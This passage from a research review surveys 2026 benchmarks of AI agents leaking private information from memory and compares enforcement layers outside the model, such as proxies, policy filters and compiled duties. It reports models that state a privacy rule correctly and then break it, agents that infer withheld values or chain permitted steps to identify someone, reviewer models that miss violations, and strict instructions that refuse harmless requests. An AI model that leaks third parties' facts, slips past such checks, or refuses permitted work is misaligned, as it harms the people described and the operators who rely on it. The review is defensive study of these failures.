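CIMemories treats every fact as the user's own. Its life events include a spouse's infidelity, but the spouse has no separate say in who hears about it. Real assistants also store facts about people other than the user. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents' memory, had Gemini send emails to outsiders. Gemini included 71% of the remembered facts at least once, although the conversations in which it sent the emails hadn't supplied them. The leaked facts included the names of family members, who are in the same position as Ana's sister.

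In those tests the agent could do its job without the private facts. *MAGPIE* tests a harder case, with 200 negotiations, each among three to seven agents whose secrets affect what they can accept. GPT-5 leaked 35.1% of the secrets when it wasn't told which facts were private, and 25.0% when it was. Gemini 2.5 Pro leaked 56.0% and 50.7%. Most of these leaks were hints, and GPT-5 revealed only 5.0% of the secrets outright when told which facts were private. GPT-5 leaked less than Gemini, but its agents all agreed on a proposal in only 5.3% of the negotiations when they weren't told which facts were private.

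Every secret in *MAGPIE* has an agent that is supposed to protect it and is penalized if the secret leaks. Ana would have no such agent. If Chen's agent negotiated with Dana's over the summary's contents, both would represent people who want the summary to be informative.

### Groups and newer models

A reply to a group has to suit everyone who reads it. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde et al., 2026) placed assistants in 562 simulated workplace chats drawn from teams of twenty. Each assistant spoke for one employee and remembered private conversations in which that employee had mentioned, for example, an illness. A colleague then asked a work question that the assistant could answer without mentioning that private information.

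GPT-5.5 leaked private information in 26.7% of group chats and in 14.2% of matching one-to-one chats, even though it was given a note on who shouldn't receive the information. The researchers asked the models directly whether sharing the information with the group would be appropriate. In many of the stronger models' leaks, the model had answered correctly and then shared the information anyway. An archive therefore shouldn't rely on an agent just because it can explain Ana's terms accurately.

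*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested models newer than those in Muses-Bench, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its 265 scenarios involve teams that share an AI system, and each fact has labels for whether the task needs it and who may see it. In one scenario, hospital staff use the system while deciding whether a patient can go home. They discuss the patient, who does not use the system.

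The table gives results for a design in which each user has an agent and the agents message each other directly. All the models had strict privacy instructions.

| Model | Unneeded facts passed on | Hidden facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 13.1% | 69.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.4% | 10.2% | 67.5% | 71.1% |
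| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.2% | 13.4% | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.4% | 11.9% | 53.9% | 58.9% |

The two newer models leaked about as much as the two older ones but found more of the information they needed. Across all models and designs, between 79.6% and 100% of runs failed. These rates overstate how badly the models did, because a single leaked or missing fact fails a run. Designs with a single shared agent also fail automatically, since Gupta and colleagues count everything that agent knows as exposed to all its users. The benchmark's labels for who may see a fact are debatable too, as human annotators agreed with them in 80.6% of cases.

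As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol passed on 0.2% of personal facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to information it needed. For example, a scheduler needs to know that an employee is busy at ten, but not that the reason is a medical appointment. In a summary about migration, an agent would probably leave out Ana's taste in music but might well include her asylum claim.

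Giving the agents a mix of private and shared memory helped them find the facts they needed, but it also caused more leaks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong user rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the privacy instructions.

### The cost of a stricter instruction

The simplest response to leaks is to tell the model to be more careful. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) tested this with an assistant that holds profiles of several people in a virtual world and answers one person's questions about another. A strict instruction told the assistant that each profile was confidential to its owner. Ruzzetti and colleagues also tried a strict privacy instruction in their group chats, this time without the note about who shouldn't receive the information.

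| Test and model | Leaks | Useful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about another person, Qwen3.6 | 47.5% → 8.8% | 75.0% → 20.5% |
| Group chats, GPT-5.5 | 49.0% → 9.3% | 82.0% → 65.8% |
| Group chats, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% → 9.2% | 74.9% → 65.8% |

In the first row, the useful answers were about things the other person had already said aloud, so refusing to give them protected nobody. A milder instruction, to use only what people had said aloud, kept 61.5% of those answers but left the leak rate at 24.4%. In the group chats, prompting GPT-5.5 to examine each piece of private information step by step gave a slightly higher rate of useful answers than the strict instruction, at 71.9%, with a leak rate of 12.9%.

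The right setting depends on how much harm a mistake would do. An archive could reasonably accept many needless refusals to protect Ana's name, but it would gain nothing from refusing requests for its public catalogue.

### After someone withdraws

Ana's withdrawal adds a further demand, because the agent must stop using something it was once allowed to know. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with assistants that several people share. The model follows long histories, averaging 223 messages and events, in which people give it facts, change who may know them and ask it to forget some. It then answers 2,218 questions. These are the results for GPT-5.4 with the whole history in front of it:

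| Setting | Authorised questions answered properly | Failures to withhold information | Failures to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% |
| Office | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% |
| Education | 85.6% | 12.8% | 7.8% |
| Household | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

GPT-5.4 was better at honouring requests to forget than at keeping information from the wrong person. With a system that retrieved only relevant passages, along with the access policy, failures to withhold information fell from 33.9% to 19.9% in the office setting. There was no such improvement in the medical setting, where the share of authorised questions answered properly fell from 91.4% to 37.1%.

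*GateMem* tests forgetting only by what the assistant reveals. It counts an item as forgotten if the assistant responds as though it has no memory of the item and doesn't confirm any part of it, even if the text is still in storage. An agent could therefore pass with Ana's interview still in its notes.

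## How well does enforcement outside the model work?

Because a model can explain Ana's terms correctly and then break them, many developers put the check in a separate component, like the university's monitor described earlier. The component checks each tool call the model proposes and allows it, refuses it, or holds it for a person to decide. It can also narrow the request before passing it on, and remove parts of the tool's reply before the model reads it.

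If Chen's agent asks the archive for every interview about migration, the component could limit the search to the interviews that Chen's project covers and remove the interviewees' names from the results. The agent would then get usable material without the names, so it couldn't repeat them.

### Hiding tools

One approach is to control which tools the agent can see. In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) put a proxy (a program that relays messages) between agents and the tools they reach through the Model Context Protocol. Each tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", and each agent has a role that allows certain tags. When an agent asks for the list of tools, the proxy leaves out those the agent's role doesn't allow. It checks again when the agent calls a tool.

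Uppala gave three small models 200 tasks in which the agent wasn't allowed to use the most relevant tool. The table shows how often the models chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | All tools visible | All visible, with a written list of allowed tools | Forbidden tools hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

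The zeros follow from the design, since the proxy hides forbidden tools from the model and would block any call to one. The middle column is more informative because it shows that a clear written rule helps some models a great deal and others very little. The models had to pick a tool in every task, which probably raised the figures in the first two columns.

In a second test, with 140 legitimate requests, the models could also decline to use a tool. Compared with the written list, the proxy raised Llama's success rate from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%. The proxy didn't refuse any legitimate call, so Uppala attributes these differences to the change in which tools the models could see.

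Hiding tools is too crude for the interview case, because the university objects only to one email recipient. Chen's agent needs the archive tool to read the interview and the email tool to write to Chen, so a proxy of this kind would have to show it both.

### Narrowing requests and filtering replies

Out-of-Band Policy Enforcement (OBPE) checks the contents of calls and replies. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two levels of policy. Whoever is responsible for the data writes an owner policy, which sets the most that any agent can get. A second policy, written for a particular agent, can restrict its access further but never expand it beyond the owner's limit.

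Here is how the two might combine when Chen's agent searches the archive:

| | Owner policy | Agent policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Interviews | Any | Migration project | Migration project |
| Maximum number of records | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Fields | Title, date, summary | Title, summary, name | Title, summary |

OBPE takes the strictest decision, with "deny" stricter than "hold for approval" and "hold for approval" stricter than "permit". It then joins the search conditions with "and", takes the lower maximum and keeps only the fields on both lists:

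fields = {title, date, summary} ∩ {title, summary, name} = {title, summary}

The agent policy includes the interviewee's name, but the agent doesn't get it because the owner policy leaves it out. These operations give the same result in any order, and adding another restriction can only shrink that result. Millstone and colleagues prove both properties under several conditions, including that every call passes through the component and that the agent can't impersonate another agent.

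The proof doesn't cover adding a new permission to the owner policy. This matters for the interview because OBPE has only one owner policy, which would have to contain Ana's, Ben's and the university's terms. One matching permission in that policy is enough to grant access unless a prohibition also matches. If Ana's terms permit partner institutions and the university's permit only staff, Dana gets access. To prevent this, the university would have to write its staff-only rule as a prohibition.

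### What happened in 3,621 trials

Millstone and colleagues tested OBPE on imitations of Jira and ServiceNow, which organisations use to track work and support requests. They gave 71 tasks to agents based on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They mainly compared agents that had six data-handling rules in their prompt with the same agents with OBPE added. A trial failed if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or a forbidden change went through.

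| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and OBPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Task completed safely and usefully | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

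The rules in the prompt made the agents reveal less in their answers but hardly changed what data they read. A second model that reviewed the agent's messages had the same weakness. It saw each message only after the agent had received the data and made any changes, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 still failed in 58.6% of trials with this reviewer.

The last two rows of the table show that OBPE reduced the share of fulfilled tasks but more than doubled the share completed safely and usefully. Both changes are possible because "fulfilled" includes tasks the agent finished by breaking the rules. Most of the tasks fulfilled with rules in the prompt alone involved such violations, while nearly all those finished with OBPE were safe.

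The policy was meant to stop much of the work that was lost. Twelve of the 71 tasks involved a request that OBPE denied or held for approval, and none of these counted as fulfilled. Agents fulfilled 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which OBPE was expected to narrow the request or filter the reply, and 90.0% of the five that it was expected to leave alone. Five tasks are too few to show how often OBPE would obstruct ordinary work.

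The percentages in the table also give more weight to scenarios with many similar tasks. The effects were smaller but still large when Millstone and colleagues weighted every scenario equally. OBPE then reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points instead of 57.4, and raised safe and useful completion by 21.8 points instead of 36.9.

A few leaks remained. In four of the 1,065 trials with full OBPE, the agent worked out a withheld email address from details it was allowed to see and included it in its answer. In another trial, the number of search results revealed something about a hidden field. Other data can reveal a value that has been removed from a reply, so an archive that hides Ana's name but releases her job and village may still identify her.

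The researchers work for Redpanda, which sells a product of this kind, and they designed the tasks themselves. They tested a simplified prototype, not the product, and released its code and the transcripts for others to check. They report a fault in the simulated search system that affected 116 trials in the main comparison. Without those trials, failures fall by 40.5 points, so the fault doesn't explain the result.

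### Turning duties into filters

In a dataspace, organisations share data under agreements that their software negotiates and stores in ODRL. The usual software decides whether to transfer a document, but it doesn't carry out a duty to anonymise one. In *Subjects, Not Authors*, Lee and Lee (2026) compile such a duty into a filter on the tool's reply.

The filter was tested on certificates of origin, which are trade documents. Fields were sorted into public facts, commercial quantities and identities, and the agreement required identities to be removed before a model read the document. In 105 test cases, protected fields reached the model's input every time, whether the duty was only an instruction in the prompt or the system controlled only which tools were visible. The compiled filter kept protected fields out in every case and didn't remove any permitted field.

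This test measured only what the software would have passed to a model, without running one. The 105 failures with the prompt were therefore certain, because an instruction to the model doesn't remove anything from the document. The filter's zero failures in 105 cases are better evidence, although the filter was built for documents structured like these, and its true failure rate could still be up to about 3.5%.

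Lee and Lee then added nine model configurations and counted 1,317 calls. When the duty was only in the prompt, the protected value reached the model in all 439 calls and appeared in 61 of the answers. With the filter, the value never reached the model or appeared in an answer. The models completed 219 of 220 ordinary tasks in both conditions, so the filter did not reduce task completion here. In a separate study of answers to hostile requests, about half the leaks occurred when the model quoted the protected value while refusing to provide it.

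The filter failed when the protected value was outside the named fields. Lee and Lee made sixteen harder cases where, for example, the value was in free text or a scanned attachment, or could be worked out from other fields. An automatic search could detect the value in seven of these cases, and the filter let it through in all seven.

That failure is serious for an archive, because an interview is almost entirely free text. The filter could remove Ana's name from the catalogue's "interviewee" field but leave it in the first line of the transcript, where Ben greets her. OBPE can mask recognisable patterns in text, but Millstone and colleagues promise only a best effort. It would be safer for a person to redact the transcript of Ana's interview and for the archive to give agents only that version.

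Filters can also enforce some other duties. In seven cases where a copy had passed its expiry date, the compiled constraint made the copy unreadable, whereas it had stayed readable without the constraint.

How soon Ana's withdrawal takes effect depends on how often the system checks that the agreement is still in force. When Lee and Lee's system checked before every action, it refused the first request 34 milliseconds after a revocation. The checks added about 20 milliseconds to each tool call, or roughly a second over fifty calls. Reusing each decision for five seconds removed nearly all of that delay but let 99 more requests through after the revocation. A version that read the agreement but not the separate register of revocations was still allowing requests when the test ended after thirty seconds. The archive's checks must therefore include the record in which staff enter withdrawals.

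### Several users at once

The systems described so far protect data from one agent at a time, whereas *Harness-MU* is for an assistant that several people share. Before the model runs, ordinary code looks up which protected records each user may see. A planning step then writes separate instructions for each user, and a separate model call answers each user without access to the others' conversations. Finally, code searches every answer for protected text that its recipient may not see, and replaces the answer with a refusal if it finds any.

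The table compares a single shared agent with *Harness-MU* on the Muses-Bench access test described earlier, with the same measures of privacy and utility.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6% → 100% | 59.7% → 98.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100% → 100% | 71.5% → 99.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0% → 100% | 69.7% → 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5% → 100% | 25.7% → 58.9% |

The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the final check searches for the same strings that the benchmark counts as leaks. Neither would detect a reworded secret. The check was still necessary, since DeepSeek's answers scored only 93.2% for privacy before it ran.

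The gains in utility are better evidence. A check that only blocks text can't make a model more helpful, so the improvement must come from the earlier steps. This fits the finding that some models refuse legitimate users when others are in the conversation. However, GPT-4.1 nano, a small and fairly old model, failed to help about four in ten authorised users. The design also uses many more tokens than a single agent, although it finished 11% sooner in a test with DeepSeek because the model calls ran in parallel.

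*Harness-MU* receives the list of authorised users in advance, so somebody has to decide whether Dana belongs on it before the software can help.

### Translating written terms into checks

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a strict test for translating written terms into formal rules. The text and the rules must lead to the same decision in every situation the system can reach. The paper warns that existing tools usually leave the translation to a model and don't validate the result.

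Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured how often a model makes mistakes when it turns a written policy into rules. Ordinary code checks each proposed rule against the tools it is supposed to control. In a customer-service benchmark, the code had to repair or reject 37% of the proposed rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop. One rule blocked every tool until the customer had logged in, including the tools for logging in. Another kind of faulty rule would have required the customer's confirmation just to look up a flight.

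Some rules work as written but misstate the policy. To find these, Yu and colleagues replay old conversations and see which successful actions the new rules would have refused. One telephone company's policy said to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the resulting rule banned payment requests for overdue bills. The replay exposed the mistake because the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful conversations.

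With the corrected rules in force, the share of the agent's changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop. The airline agent made fewer changes, 116 compared with 353, but completed more of its tasks. A more lenient reading of the airline's confirmation clause lowers its rate before enforcement from 66.3% to 36.8%.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) involves a reviewer earlier, before the system writes any policy. It splits the written requirements into small statements, and a person or a model approves each one. The approved statements determine which requests the policy must allow and the most it may allow. A verifier checks the policy against both limits, and the model revises it until it passes. In 200 cases with a known correct policy, AutoCedar's policy was equivalent to the correct one in 89.0%, compared with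 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly.

Two of AutoCedar's features suit the interview. If a text doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted uses is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. Ben's silence about summaries raises the same question. If one sentence allows what another denies, the conflict goes back for review instead of being settled automatically by deny-overrides. But Vatsa and colleagues concede that later checks can't detect a mistake in the approved vocabulary. In their example, band members may download their own band's album. If the system records only that someone is "a band member", members of every band can download it, and the verifier won't detect the error.

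A translated policy can also be too strict. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) use one model to write rules, a program to check them for errors and contradictions, and a second model to judge their meaning. Their system covered more of an 88-rule medical policy than earlier researchers, who had coded 23 of the rules by hand. When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of ordinary tasks, the new rules blocked 253 of the 259 runs that tried to change a medical record. They present this as a sign of wide coverage, and many of the runs did break the policy, for example by not getting confirmation first. But an overly strict rule set would produce the same figure. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may switch off protections that get in the way too often.

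Duties are harder to translate than prohibitions because the software has to do something. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a compiler for car assistants. It can handle a rule such as closing windows that are more than 20% open when the assistant turns on the air conditioning. If the compiler can't match a duty to a valid tool call, it keeps the rule only as advice to the model. Ben's demand for credit could also become only advice. The archive would need a list of such rules, or its staff might think the software was enforcing them.

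### Who may publish a policy

An agent could draft an archive's policies faster than an archivist, but Lee and Lee would never let it publish them. The decision point enforces whatever policy is published, so an agent that could publish could write its own rules. Even an agent that isn't trying to do so works from documents that someone else may have written to influence it. In their design, a person reviews the draft, and a separate service that no agent can reach issues a single-use approval for that exact text.

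The reviewer has to watch more than the policy. Suppose the archive sorts its fields into classes 0, 1 and 2, from least to most sensitive, and has two rules:

- Partner institutions may read class 0 fields.
- The filter must remove class 2 fields before a model reads a record.

Ana's home village is in class 2. If an agent proposes moving it to class 0 and a reviewer approves the change because it looks like a minor correction, partner institutions will be allowed to see the village and the filter will stop removing it, even though neither rule has changed.

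Lee and Lee tested 90 edits to a policy and its field classes by comparing the decisions on 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. Six edits changed only a field's class, and all six altered permissions and narrowed the duty to remove data. A checker that compared policy texts missed all six because the text had not changed, while one that also looked at field classes flagged them all. Another 69 edits changed permissions or duties through the policy text. The checker missed 33 of these when it used a narrow definition of a risky change and none when it used a broad one, but the broad definition also made it flag all 15 edits that had no effect.

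Flagging an edit only sends it to a human reviewer, and Lee and Lee didn't test whether reviewers would recognise harmful edits. They simulated the workload and found that a central office would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 organisations. Reviewers with too many drafts may start approving them without reading closely.

Lee and Lee also found a gap in ODRL. An agent can be a party to an ODRL policy, but the language's terms for passing an asset to someone else assume that the asset moves. If Chen's agent asks a second agent to work on the interview inside the archive, the file stays where it is, and ODRL has no standard term Ana could use to restrict the second agent. The delegation limits described earlier are set on Chen's side, not by Ana. Lee and Lee propose letting the data's owner limit the fields, actions, purpose and number of steps in any further delegation. They haven't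 tested the idea, and it wouldn't stop Chen's agent from telling the second agent what it had read.

### Mistaken policies and permitted steps

Software can enforce the wrong policy perfectly. If an archivist enters the staff-only rule but forgets Ana's ban on disclosing her name, agents will pass every check and still give her name to staff. Millstone and colleagues note that automatic analysis can find rules that contradict each other or have no effect, but can't determine whether a valid policy is what the organisation intended. They recommend giving the people affected a way to challenge a wrong label or limit. Ana could challenge a mistake only if she knew what the archive had recorded about her.

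Lee and Lee's system can also miss harm from a series of permitted steps, because it checks each action separately. For example, an agent might identify Ana by looking up the date of an anonymous interview and then the archive's visitor list for that day. Lee and Lee think this is probably the most important threat they leave open, because planning agents work by breaking a goal into permitted steps. They have considered a limit on how many sensitive fields an agent may see in one session, but they haven't designed one.

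Cedar, the policy language behind several of these systems, doesn't store earlier requests either, so the surrounding software has to supply the history. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules can refer to earlier calls in a session and can send doubtful cases to a model or a person, but it reports no test results. A rule about sequences also works only for combinations that somebody has foreseen. The archivist could forbid agents to combine interview dates with the visitor list, but only after realising that the two together identify Ana.
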